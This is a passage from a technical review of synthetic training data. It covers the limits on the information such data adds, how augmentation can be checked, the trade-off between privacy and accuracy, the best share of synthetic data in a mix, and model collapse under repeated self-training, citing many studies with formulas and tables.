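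It does show that the guarantee for full coverage has little practical use here. Suppose a detector labels 99% of real photographs as real, but only 1% of synthetic ones. Even if the generator could in principle produce every photograph, the density ratio must be at least 99 somewhere. The limit on the excess error would then be about ten times the ordinary one, and it would take almost 10,000 times as many images to offset this.

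### Why ordinary models do better

Ordinary training gave much more encouraging results. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 architectures from 14 families on synthetic images alone and tested each on both synthetic and real images. For each image generator, models with lower synthetic error also tended to have lower real error. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a linear fit on synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error (r² = 0.92). Because the real and synthetic images could be told apart almost perfectly, the researchers attribute the relationship to the built-in tendencies of neural networks. Why these tendencies help so much is still unknown.

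The correlation can help a developer choose between architectures trained on one synthetic dataset, but it does not show how high the real error will be or which generator to use. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, the ranking of five generators reversed exactly when the researchers tested the classifiers on real images instead of synthetic ones. The 90 architectures behind the correlation also ranged from very simple networks to modern ones, and such a wide range of quality makes a strong correlation more likely.

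Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate on data from a different distribution, but wrong labels could weaken or reverse this relationship. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can make one accuracy fall as the other rises. The animal images had fairly reliable labels because each one copied a photograph of a known species, but many synthetic datasets have no such source for their labels.

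### Data generated from a dataset adds no new facts

The gaps in a synthetic dataset often come from the real data behind it. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, distinguish generators that use outside sources from those fitted only to the dataset they are meant to enlarge. They call the second approach bootstrapped augmentation and argue that it cannot supply information about people or conditions that the original dataset lacks.

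Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove a version of this for statistical estimates. Let θ be the unknown quantity, $X$ the real sample and $S$ the synthetic records generated from it. The probability of getting both datasets is

$$p_\theta(X, S) = p_\theta(X)\; q(S \mid X)$$

The second factor does not contain θ, so once a researcher has $X$, the synthetic records provide no further evidence for one value of θ over another. Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine θ, is therefore the same with or without the synthetic records: $I_{X,S}(\theta) = I_X(\theta)$.

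Suppose 60 of 100 people in a survey answer yes. A 95% confidence interval for the share in the population runs from about 50% to 70%. A generator fitted to the survey then adds 1,000 answers, about 600 of them yes. A researcher who treats all 1,100 answers as real will calculate a narrower 95% interval, from 57% to 63%. If the true share is 60% and the researcher repeats the whole procedure many times, the intervals calculated this way will contain it only about 43% of the time.

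Dale and colleagues also prove that synthetic records cannot contain more information about θ than the sample that produced them. A file of a million synthetic patients based on 200 real ones contains at most as much information about θ as those 200, so its users need to know the size of the original sample. If a researcher adds the file to real data that includes some of the same 200 patients, those patients count twice.

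Bootstrapped augmentation may still improve a model, because a learning algorithm may not extract everything its data contains. Smoother data can also act as regularisation, as it seemed to do for the linear classifiers of heart disease. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but cite comparisons in which it was at most slightly greater than that of SMOTE or of repeating rare records.

### Where outside information comes from

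Most useful synthetic data draws on something besides the original dataset. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, express this using mutual information $I$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let $T$ be the task, $D$ the original data, $E$ an external signal such as a test or a fixed judge, and $Z$ the trained model. Then

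$$I(T; Z) \le I(T; D) + I(T; E \mid D)$$

The last term is the information about the task that the external signal adds to the data. Without this signal, the term is zero, and the model cannot contain more information about the task than the data does.

The signal can take several forms:

| Outside information | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A known symmetry | Rotating photographs so that a classifier ignores their orientation | A rotated 6 becomes a 9 |
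| A physical theory | Simulated scans for training a model to reconstruct MRI images | The theory may omit something |
| A checker | Keeping only the generated programs that pass a set of tests | It enforces only what it tests |
| Human judgement | Asking people which of two generated answers they prefer | It reflects those people's preferences |
| Another dataset or a pretrained model | Writing better captions for an image generator's training pictures | It may contain little about the target population |

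Dale and colleagues describe the first two, along with human judgement, as ways to build existing knowledge into a model without writing it into its equations. The last row explains why a large pretrained generator can help a small dataset. A model trained on millions of photographs may have learned what a snow-covered street looks like even if the developer has no pictures of one, but it may have learned far less about patients with a rare disease at a particular hospital.

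Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, challenge the idea that a fixed program cannot create information. They point out that the standard inequalities assume a learner with unlimited computing power. The game-playing system AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess using only the rules and games against itself. The rules already determine the best move in every position, so by the standard account those games added no information, but AlphaZero still learned a great deal from them because its computing power was limited.

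In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 applications of a simple rule. With one rule, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With another, they made no progress, and with a third, they kept improving as computing power increased. Similar programs that take the same amount of computation to run can therefore produce data that differ greatly in how much a model can learn from them. Finzi and colleagues caution that learning more structure from data does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

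Their objection is convincing when the missing answers follow from what the developer already has. Computation can find a chess move from the rules or a proof from the axioms. But it cannot recover the blood pressures of an unmeasured group of patients, because those do not follow from other patients' records.

### Checking needs the data that is missing

Even with outside information, a developer has to find out whether the synthetic data helped. In Kulynych and colleagues' formulation, augmentation succeeds if

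$$L_{\text{target}}(\text{augmented model}) < L_{\text{target}}(\text{original model})$$

where $L_{\text{target}}$ is the average error among the people or cases for whom the model is intended. Estimating either side requires labelled real examples from that population. A shortage of such examples is often the reason for using synthetic data in the first place, so the developer may be unable to check the result. Ktena and colleagues could confirm their gains on skin photographs because they had labelled test images from the target populations, which a clinic might not have.

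The problem is less severe when the developer has some real data. Kulynych and colleagues note that testing a model may take only hundreds of examples, while training it would take thousands. With 400 test patients and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. But if a group makes up 5% of the patients, it has only 20 patients in the test, and its margin of error is about 16 points. A test set can therefore be large enough to measure overall accuracy but far too small to measure accuracy for the group that the synthetic data was supposed to help.

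Unlabelled records from the target population can sometimes replace labelled ones. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe a method that applies when the same features imply the same label probabilities in both populations. A hospital calculates its model's errors on its own labelled patients, but gives more weight to kinds of patient who are more common at the target hospital. If a kind of patient is ten times as common there, each such patient counts ten times. This weight is the density ratio again, so the method, like the guarantee for full coverage, fails when the first hospital has no patients of some kind found at the target hospital, because it then has no errors for them to weight.

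### Estimates that have no test set

Checking is harder still when researchers want to estimate a number, such as the average effect of a drug. They can compare a classifier's predictions with known labels, but they don't know the drug's true effect. El Kababji and colleagues proposed in 2025 that clinical trials with too few participants could add synthetic patients from a generator fitted to the real ones. They tested whether this method reproduced known results. Kulynych and colleagues object that a trial that is actually short of patients has no complete result to compare with, and that standard confidence intervals are invalid for the combined data.

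They recommend methods that use real measurements to correct for the generator's errors. One is prediction-powered inference. Suppose researchers have measured the blood pressure $y$ of $n$ patients and have only the age, weight and medical history $x$ of another $N$ patients from the same population. A model $f$, trained on other people, predicts the missing values. The estimated average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

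The first part is the average prediction for the unmeasured patients, and the second corrects it by the average error on the measured ones. If every prediction is 5 points too high, the second part subtracts 5.

With 100 measured patients and a standard deviation of 15, the ordinary average has a standard error of 1.5. If the model explains 40% of the variance and there are 10,000 unmeasured patients, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.17, the same as measuring about 166 patients. The extra precision comes from real information about the 10,000 patients and from the data that trained the model. If the model predicted badly, there would be little or no gain.

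The method works for averages, quantiles and some regressions, but not for every kind of analysis. Most such methods also require real records with some values missing. Kulynych and colleagues report that research on guarantees for fully synthetic records has only recently begun.

### Accuracy against privacy

A hospital that shares a synthetic file in place of its real records wants outside researchers to get the same answers they would get from the originals, without learning anything about individual patients. Kulynych and colleagues explain that no file can guarantee both for a large enough set of questions.

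Suppose a file reveals that 13 patients have hepatitis and that 12 of them were not born on 4 May 1950. If the hospital has only one patient with that birth date, anyone who knows the patient's birth date can infer that the patient has hepatitis. Small errors in the counts would hide this diagnosis, but Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that an attacker who gets enough approximately correct answers to questions about the data can combine them to reconstruct almost everyone's records. The number of questions required grows only in proportion to the number of people.

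A synthetic file with 50 yes-or-no columns has 1,225 pairs of columns and 19,600 groups of three. If the file is based on 10,000 patients, the groups of three alone outnumber the patients. If the counts for all these pairs and groups are guaranteed to be accurate, an attacker can use them to infer private information about the patients, even though every row describes an invented person.

Differential privacy prevents this by limiting accuracy. Abdel-Azim and colleagues give the example of calculating a private average, which usually starts by capping extreme values so that no single person can affect the result too much. Suppose 1% of people earn $1 million, everyone else earns less than $200,000, and the method caps incomes at $200,000. The average will be $8,000 too low, and more records will not correct it because the method deliberately removes part of the tail.

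The conflict also applies to systems that answer researchers' questions one at a time. The way around it is to promise accuracy for only a limited set of analyses. The United States Census Bureau did this for the 2020 census after researchers showed that they could reconstruct individual responses from the 2010 results. It added noise but kept selected statistics accurate enough for purposes such as drawing electoral districts, although critics objected to the effects on some groups. For simpler tables, AIM and MST can guarantee both privacy and the accuracy of chosen counts, which general-purpose diffusion models usually cannot.

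Kulynych and colleagues point out that if a hospital knows exactly which analyses people want, it can often run them itself and publish the results. A synthetic file is more useful when many people need different results of a known kind, such as counts by age, sex and district. The European Health Data Space, an EU programme for sharing health records, has much broader aims, including drug development and research into the causes of disease. Its users will want analyses that nobody can list in advance. For these analyses, Kulynych and colleagues recommend controlled access to the real data, for example in a secure computing environment. Researchers could still use a synthetic file to look for hypotheses, provided they then test those hypotheses on the real records.

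## How much synthetic data helps or harms performance

Synthetic data can replace most of the real data a model would otherwise need, make no difference, or leave the model worse than one trained on real data alone. The result depends on the share of synthetic data, the amount of real data available and how well the synthetic data matches the task. This is true even in a single round of training, before any model is trained on its predecessors' output.

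### Rephrased web pages and synthetic textbooks

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They made synthetic data from unfiltered pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A language model rewrote some pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English and others as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters on topics suggested by keywords from the pages. The researchers judged each model by its loss on other human-written text. Loss is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

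| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web pages | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Clearly higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web pages | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web pages | Higher loss |

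A fivefold or tenfold speed-up corresponds to a smaller change in the loss itself. Kang and colleagues describe the loss after training on $D$ tokens as

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $E$ is the loss that remains with unlimited data, and $B$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. If β were 0.3, for example, ten times as much data would halve the first term and leave $E$ unchanged.

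The researchers trained about 400 more models to find the best share of synthetic data. For pages rewritten in clear English, the best share was about 30% at every size they tried. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small experiments to about 30% in larger ones. The 30% figure is approximate because they tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. Small models did best when synthetic textbooks made up less than 5% of the data.

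The plain web pages had word frequencies closer to the test text than any other training set, and the synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary. Closer resemblance to the test text therefore does not explain why the mixtures performed better. But the web pages were unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rephrasing may have come from cleaning them up.

### Experiments that favour a higher share

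Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, obtained good results with much more synthetic text. The researchers, mainly at Hugging Face, had a small language model rewrite web pages in four formats. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores, out of 100, on twelve benchmarks.

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web pages |
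|---|---|---|
| Maths problem with solution | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| List of common questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The source pages alone scored 11.82. The best of the four web datasets compared, DCLM, scored 13.77, and every mixture scored higher than DCLM. The difference between the two maths results is too small to distinguish from chance.

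When the researchers varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, every mixture beat DCLM. The best mixtures were 60% to 80% synthetic and scored about 16.8. Their synthetic share was at least twice what Kang and colleagues recommend, and differences in how the teams measured success may explain much of the gap. Predicting ordinary human text requires a wide range of vocabulary and style, which rephrasing narrows. Most benchmarks test whether a model can give a specific answer, and training on pages rewritten as questions and answers gives it practice at that.

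Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking data that resembles the benchmarks for better data. The gains were also uneven. The table format raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading test, by 18.72 points, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, from 9.25 to 7.66. Mixing in web pages restored much of this everyday knowledge.

Two teams found that a larger generator does not always produce better training text, just as newer image generators can produce worse training pictures. In Kang and colleagues' tests, text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion one, but text from a 70-billion one was no better still. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, training on maths problems written by a 1-billion-parameter model gave a score of 15.31, compared with 14.76 for problems written by a 27-billion one.

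Variety in synthetic data seems to matter more for performance than neatness. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 maths problems from each of two generators, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. Every Qwen 3 problem had a clearly marked solution, but 115 began with identical text. Only 68% of the SmolLM2 problems had complete solutions, but no opening appeared more than three times, and models trained on SmolLM2's data performed better. SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text, so variety may not be the only reason.

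The best share of synthetic data may also change with the size of the model being trained. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), it was about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger model wasn't tested above 25%, so its best share could be higher. Kang and colleagues found a weak opposite trend, in which larger models did slightly worse at high synthetic shares.

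### Training on synthetic text alone

Kang and colleagues found no advantage in replacing web pages entirely with rephrased ones. But on Niklaus and colleagues' benchmarks, all four synthetic formats beat the pages they came from, even with no web text mixed in. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports a similar result for German. Its developers rewrote web text of low educational quality as textbooks, children's textbooks or blog posts, producing 73 billion tokens. A model trained only on the rewritten text matched models trained on text that was better to begin with.

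*It's All Training* presents a stronger case for full replacement. Its researchers trained three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their data. One used SYNTH, the synthetic dataset built from Wikipedia articles, another used English Wikipedia, and the third used educational PDF documents. The Wikipedia and PDF models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the researchers gave them some extra training on conversations and test questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

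Niklaus and colleagues tested SYNTH too, and it scored 10.03, below three of their four web datasets. They trained on 21 billion tokens, compared with more than 150 billion in *It's All Training*, and used general web pages and different benchmarks. Any of these differences could have changed the ranking. SYNTH also covers a limited range of topics, and models trained on it did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge.

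### What developers report about their own data

NVIDIA describes several new synthetic datasets in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), its report on a 550-billion-parameter language model. The company tested them by adding them to the training data of related models for 100 billion tokens.

| Data added | Test | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions modelled on public datasets | GPQA (advanced science) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
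| Questions modelled on public datasets | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Questions modelled on public datasets | Programming, average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Questions modelled on public datasets | Common sense, average | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Questions modelled on public datasets | Maths, average | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Factual questions from Wikipedia | SimpleQA, as multiple choice | 40.2 | 50.2 |
| Legal texts and questions | LegalBench | 64.6 | 74.7 |

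The gains were largest where the new data had a narrow target. NVIDIA based its questions only on the training portions of the public datasets, so it did not copy the tests. But a model trained on many questions in a benchmark's style may do better partly because it has learned the format. The legal collection also contains real regulations and expert annotations, so its ten-point gain is not due to synthetic data alone. Maths scores hardly moved, perhaps because they were already high.

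*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes open-source models whose developers used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens and deliberately left most of them unchecked. They did not compare maths solutions with reference answers or run the generated programs. They thought strict filtering would discard useful text and make the data less varied. To look for repetition, they tested how well the data compressed, since repetitive text compresses into less space. It compressed much like natural web text and code. This test can reveal repeated wording but not wrong answers. They also report that maths and chat-style data helped small models quickly before the gains levelled off, while web text became more valuable as models grew.

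### Counting branches on canola plants

Experiments with images can separate the effects of quantity and proportions more cleanly. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026) trained a small neural network to count branches on canola plants that had between 1 and 40. They used 400 real photographs for training and 288 for testing. A program that simulates plant growth supplied as many extra images as they wanted, each with an exact branch count. They repeated every experiment five times.

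A network trained only on real photographs had an average error of 1.069 branches. Adding seven synthetic images for each real one reduced the error to 0.988. Ratios from 5 to 22 synthetic images per real one generally helped, but larger ratios made the network perform worse than with real photographs alone.

In these runs, the simulator determined how common each branch count was. The researchers then chose those proportions themselves, using 18,000 synthetic images (45 for each real one).

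| Branch counts in the synthetic images | Average error |
|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 1.069 |
| Every count equally common | 1.700 |
| Same proportions as the real photographs | 0.942 |
| Nine tenths of the way from equal to real proportions | 0.927 |
| Real proportions, smoothed | 0.912 |

Training on equal proportions of each branch count greatly harmed performance, even though every label was correct. When an image is ambiguous, a network relies on how common each answer was during training. Suppose a photograph fits 10 and 20 branches equally well, but plants with 10 are four times as common. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 12, but a network trained on equal numbers of both would estimate 15.

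Smoothing shares some of each count's frequency with neighbouring counts, so the network sees a few more examples of rare counts. Adding even more of these examples raised the error, to 0.993 with at least 10 synthetic images for every count and 1.109 with at least 100. The differences among the best three results in the table are small, given that two separate tests of the real proportions gave 0.942 and 0.955. The researchers also calculated the real proportions from all their photographs, including the test set, which a grower with new plants could not do.

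Doubling the number of synthetic images to 36,000 raised the error of the best interpolated mixture from 0.927 to 1.211, which was worse than using none. The labels were still exact and the proportions nearly right, so the likely cause is that simulated plants do not look quite like real ones. Better proportions did let the network benefit from more synthetic images. Using 45 per real photograph helped once the proportions matched, whereas more than 22 had been harmful before.

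### Brain tumour scans

The same synthetic images can help one classifier and not another. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, Noriega Cedeño (2026) trained twelve GANs, one for each combination of diagnosis and viewing direction. He added their output to 4,896 real scans, at a synthetic-to-real ratio of 1:1 or 2:1, and tested three classifiers on 1,000 other real scans.

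He also tried filtering the synthetic scans, rejecting any that looked more unusual than 97.5% of the real ones and then choosing a varied selection from the rest. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Classifier | Real only | One synthetic per real | Two synthetic per real | One per real, filtered | Two per real, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80.69% | 80.30% | 80.32% | 79.59% | 80.29% |
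| Small convolutional network | 93.92% | 94.92% | 94.99% | 94.70% | 94.67% |
| MobileViTV2 | 94.18% | 94.91% | 94.96% | 94.98% | 94.70% |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, gained nothing. Its input was a fixed description of each scan, produced by a network trained on ordinary photographs, so new scans could not improve that description. The small convolutional network learned directly from the scans and improved a little, but its gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

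MobileViTV2, a larger network pretrained on photographs, showed the clearest benefit. Noriega Cedeño estimates its gain with one filtered synthetic scan per real scan at 1.02 points, although the averages in the table differ by only 0.80. At that ratio, filtering made almost no difference to MobileViTV2, and with two synthetic scans per real scan, the model did slightly worse with filtered scans than with unfiltered ones. Filtered scans also made the random forest significantly worse at recognising pituitary tumours.

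Each generator was trained on only 310 to 521 real scans, and by one measure even the best covered less than 9% of the variation in them, so the modest gains are unsurprising. The study did not compare GAN images with simpler methods such as flipping or cropping real scans, which take far less computation than training twelve generators.

### Generating only for hard examples

A developer can also choose which real examples to imitate. In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) generated variants only of images that a classifier was slow to learn. To find these images, they trained the classifier briefly, divided the images into two groups according to its outputs, and selected the group with the higher average loss. They then added noise to each selected image and used a diffusion model to remove it, which produced a similar picture with different details.

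On two standard collections of small photographs, generating one synthetic variant of each of the hardest 30% or 40% of images gave better results than generating one for every image or for the same number of images chosen at random. Across the main experiments, this selective method improved accuracy by up to 2.8 points. It also worked with another generation technique. On a set of flower photographs, generating from every image raised the error from 8.55% to 8.92%, while generating only from the hard ones reduced it to 8.08%.

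Repeating the hard images takes less computation than generating variants, but using more than two copies of each harmed the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified network trained on images that each contain a useful feature and some random detail. With $k$ copies of an image, training gives its random detail $k$ times the weight, so the network starts to memorise it. Generated variants keep the feature but have different random details, so no single detail gets extra weight. They got their best results on the two collections of small photographs with five versions of each hard image.

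The variants had to stay close to the original images. When the diffusion model started from pure noise instead of a real image, the classifier did worse than it did with no synthetic data. Too little noise was also a problem because it produced near copies of the originals.

de Souza and Zanchettin (2025), in *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples*, appear to recommend the opposite, since they remove hard records. But they remove hard synthetic records, while Nguyen and colleagues imitate hard real ones. A real image with a reliable label may be hard because it shows something unusual. A synthetic record may be hard because its label is wrong.

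In about 18,000 experiments on six medical tables, de Souza and Zanchettin found no single best amount of synthetic data. Adding 23% usually changed little, 45% was often harmless, and many models began to deteriorate at 68%. At 91%, performance typically fell significantly, especially when the researchers had not removed hard records.

### The best share

The best shares in these experiments range from about an eighth in *Continually self-improving AI* to seven eighths in the canola study's test of ratios. The earlier example of estimating a mean helps explain such a wide range. With $n$ real values, a standard deviation of 1 and a shared bias $b$ in the synthetic values, let $s$ be the synthetic share of the combined data. Then

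$$\text{mean squared error} = s^2b^2 + \frac{1-s}{n}, \qquad s_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{2nb^2}$$

If the second formula gives 1 or more, adding synthetic values always helps.

| Real values | Bias | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | No upper limit |
| 100 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 3.1% |

The best share of synthetic data falls to a quarter when the amount of real data quadruples or when the bias in the synthetic data doubles. A share that worked with 400 real photographs is therefore a poor guide for someone who has 40,000, or who has a less accurate simulator.

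The formula applies when the developer adds synthetic data to a fixed amount of real data, as in the canola study. Kang and colleagues instead fixed the total number of tokens, so every synthetic token replaced a real one. In the example of estimating a mean, this could only do harm, because it would add bias without increasing the number of values. The gains from rephrasing must therefore come from something the example leaves out. Rewritten pages may be cleaner or easier to learn from than the pages they replace.

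When real text is scarce, developers have to weigh adding synthetic text against repeating the real text. *Continually self-improving AI* notes that a model learns less from each further pass through the same real text, which makes new synthetic text more attractive.

### Matching the task

Gan and Liu (2025), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, set out in mathematical terms why a mismatch matters. Let P be the distribution of real examples of the task, G the generator's general output, and Q the finished synthetic dataset's distribution. The difference between a model's average loss on the real task and its loss on the synthetic training data is at most

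$$C\,[\,TV(P,G) + TV(G,Q)\,] + \text{gap}_Q$$

Here $C$ is the largest possible loss, and $TV$ is the greatest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The last term is the ordinary gap between training data and new data from the same synthetic source. The limit can be very loose. For example, if a careful prompt makes a general chatbot write realistic medical notes, Q moves close to P, but both remain far from G. The limit therefore stays high even though the data is good.

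Gan and Liu argue that synthetic data helps more when the generator adds information not in the prompt. They measure this added information as the output's total variability minus the part the prompt accounts for. Random mistakes also increase variability, so a high value does not mean the added information is true.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that only 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people often use language models for chat. Adding synthetic conversations to better match this use improved results, but the benefit levelled off quickly. At the scale of trillions of tokens, it became important to generate data with several different methods.

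*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) also found that mixing formats helped. An 8-billion-parameter model learned the contents of a set of texts better when trained on both synthetic documents and synthetic questions about the texts than when trained on the synthetic documents alone. With both, it answered questions 4.4% more accurately, in relative terms, than a system that looked up passages in the original texts.

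Some synthetic data helps without resembling the task. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), researchers trained models on artificial sequences, not human language, before training them on ordinary text. At 3 billion parameters, this saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training. They found no consistent sign that the models had learned anything like grammar, and they suggest that future sequences should instead give practice at retrieving information from far back in a text.

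### Tasks with checkable answers

A program can often check whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests. This allows a developer to build a dataset that is more accurate than its generator. Suppose the generator is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the correct share is

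$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If the generator is right 30% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, about 96% of the accepted answers are correct. The developer can keep generating answers until enough are accepted.

Many tasks have no such checker. No program can confirm that a generated scan shows a real form of glioma, a type of brain tumour, or that a generated comment is one a Reddit user would write. A developer can use another model to filter the examples, but a weak filter helps little. If it accepts 80% of good examples and 60% of bad ones, the share of good examples in the dataset rises only from 30% to about 36%. For some of these tasks, the dataset could be wrong even if every example is acceptable, because the goal is to reproduce how people or patients vary.

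Checkable labels don't guarantee that synthetic data will improve performance either. The canola simulator provided the exact branch count for every plant, but training on equal numbers of plants with each count still raised the error by more than half.

Unchecked answers can also be useful. About a third of the maths problems that SmolLM2 wrote for Niklaus and colleagues lacked complete solutions, but a model trained on a mix of these problems and web pages still outperformed one trained on DCLM. At this early stage of training, a model may be learning vocabulary, common facts and the form of an argument more than individual answers, and scattered mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. Developers have more reason to check the answers if they want the model to give correct final answers.

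Checking solutions also changes the mix of problems in the dataset. Suppose a generator attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the check keeps every correct solution and removes every wrong one, hard problems make up 10% of the dataset. To restore the balance, the developer would need nine times as many attempts at hard problems as at easy ones.

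## Training repeatedly on generated data

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on generated data once. If that model then generates the data for the next one, its errors become part of what the next model learns, and the cycle can continue for many generations. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. A developer can set up such a cycle deliberately, but it can also arise by accident, because people publish chatbots' text on the web and developers collect web pages to train new models.

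### A normal distribution refitted to its own samples

The simplest example uses single numbers. Suppose blood pressures in a population follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 15. A program repeats these steps:

1. Take 100 values, which come from real patients in the first generation.
2. Calculate their mean and variance.
3. Draw 100 new values from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
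4. Discard the old values and return to step 2 with the new ones.

The program uses the maximum-likelihood variance, which is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample mean sits in the middle of these particular values, so the distances come out slightly too small on average. With $n$ values per generation,

$$E[\sigma^2_{t+1} \mid \sigma^2_t] = \left(1-\frac1n\right)\sigma^2_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E[\sigma^2_t] = \left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma^2_0$$

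With 100 values, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37% of the original (0.99^100).

| Generations | Average variance left | Median variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% |

The median is lower than the average because a few runs happen to keep most of their variance, which raises the average. After 100 generations, about one run in ten still has more than 80% of the original variance, and about one in ten has 2% or less. In the median run, the standard deviation has fallen from 15 to about 5.5.

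The mean also drifts, because each new sample's mean differs from the previous one by a random amount and nothing corrects the difference. The expected squared error of the mean after $t$ generations is $\sigma_0^2\,(1-(1-1/n)^t)$, which equals the average variance lost from the data. After 100 generations, the typical error is about 12 points. The program therefore tends to end with a narrow cluster of values around the wrong blood pressure.

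Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 values per generation, the average variance after 100 generations is still 99% of the original. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the average variance never falls below about 98%. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that this kind of refitting leads to collapse unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the program keeps the earlier data.

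### The Nature study

The best-known study of the problem is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, July 2024). It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tails of the data distribution, from late collapse, in which the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance.

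Categorical data illustrates how the tail of a distribution disappears. If one generation's sample includes no patients with a rare condition, the model fitted to it gives that condition a probability of zero, so no later generation can contain it. Eventually only one category remains, and the chance that a given category is the one left equals its original share of the data. A condition found in 1% of patients therefore has a 99% chance of vanishing and a 1% chance of becoming the only diagnosis.

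Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse mainly to sampling errors, which would disappear with unlimited data. Two other causes would remain. The type of model may be unable to represent the data's true distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model.

For normal distributions, they prove that the variance shrinks to zero even with an unbiased estimate, which divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance stays constant with this estimate, but only because a shrinking share of runs have very large variances. With 100 values per generation, the median variance after 100 generations is about 36% of the original.

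They also tested OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on text from Wikipedia. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The next generation of the model trained on that dataset and wrote another. Training on the real text had reduced perplexity on real test text from 115 to 34. Training later generations on synthetic text alone raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

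The later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would hardly ever have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

Two of the researchers' choices made collapse more likely. In their proofs and in the experiment with the larger losses, every generation discards all earlier data. They also generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so sharpens the output as a low temperature does. They advised preserving access to the original data and continuing to collect text from people.

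Image generators also deteriorate when their own output fully replaces real training data. In *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025) trained GANs and diffusion models on photographs of flowers, then repeatedly retrained them on their own output. The generated pictures became less like the photographs, and classifiers trained on the generated pictures became worse at recognising real flowers.

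### Replacing and accumulating data

Developers rarely discard their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared what happens when each generation's output replaces the earlier data and when it is added to the real data and all earlier synthetic data.

They proved the difference for linear regression. The first model learns from $n$ real records with $d$ features and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It then produces new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from them. The expected error of the model in generation $t$, measured against the truth, is

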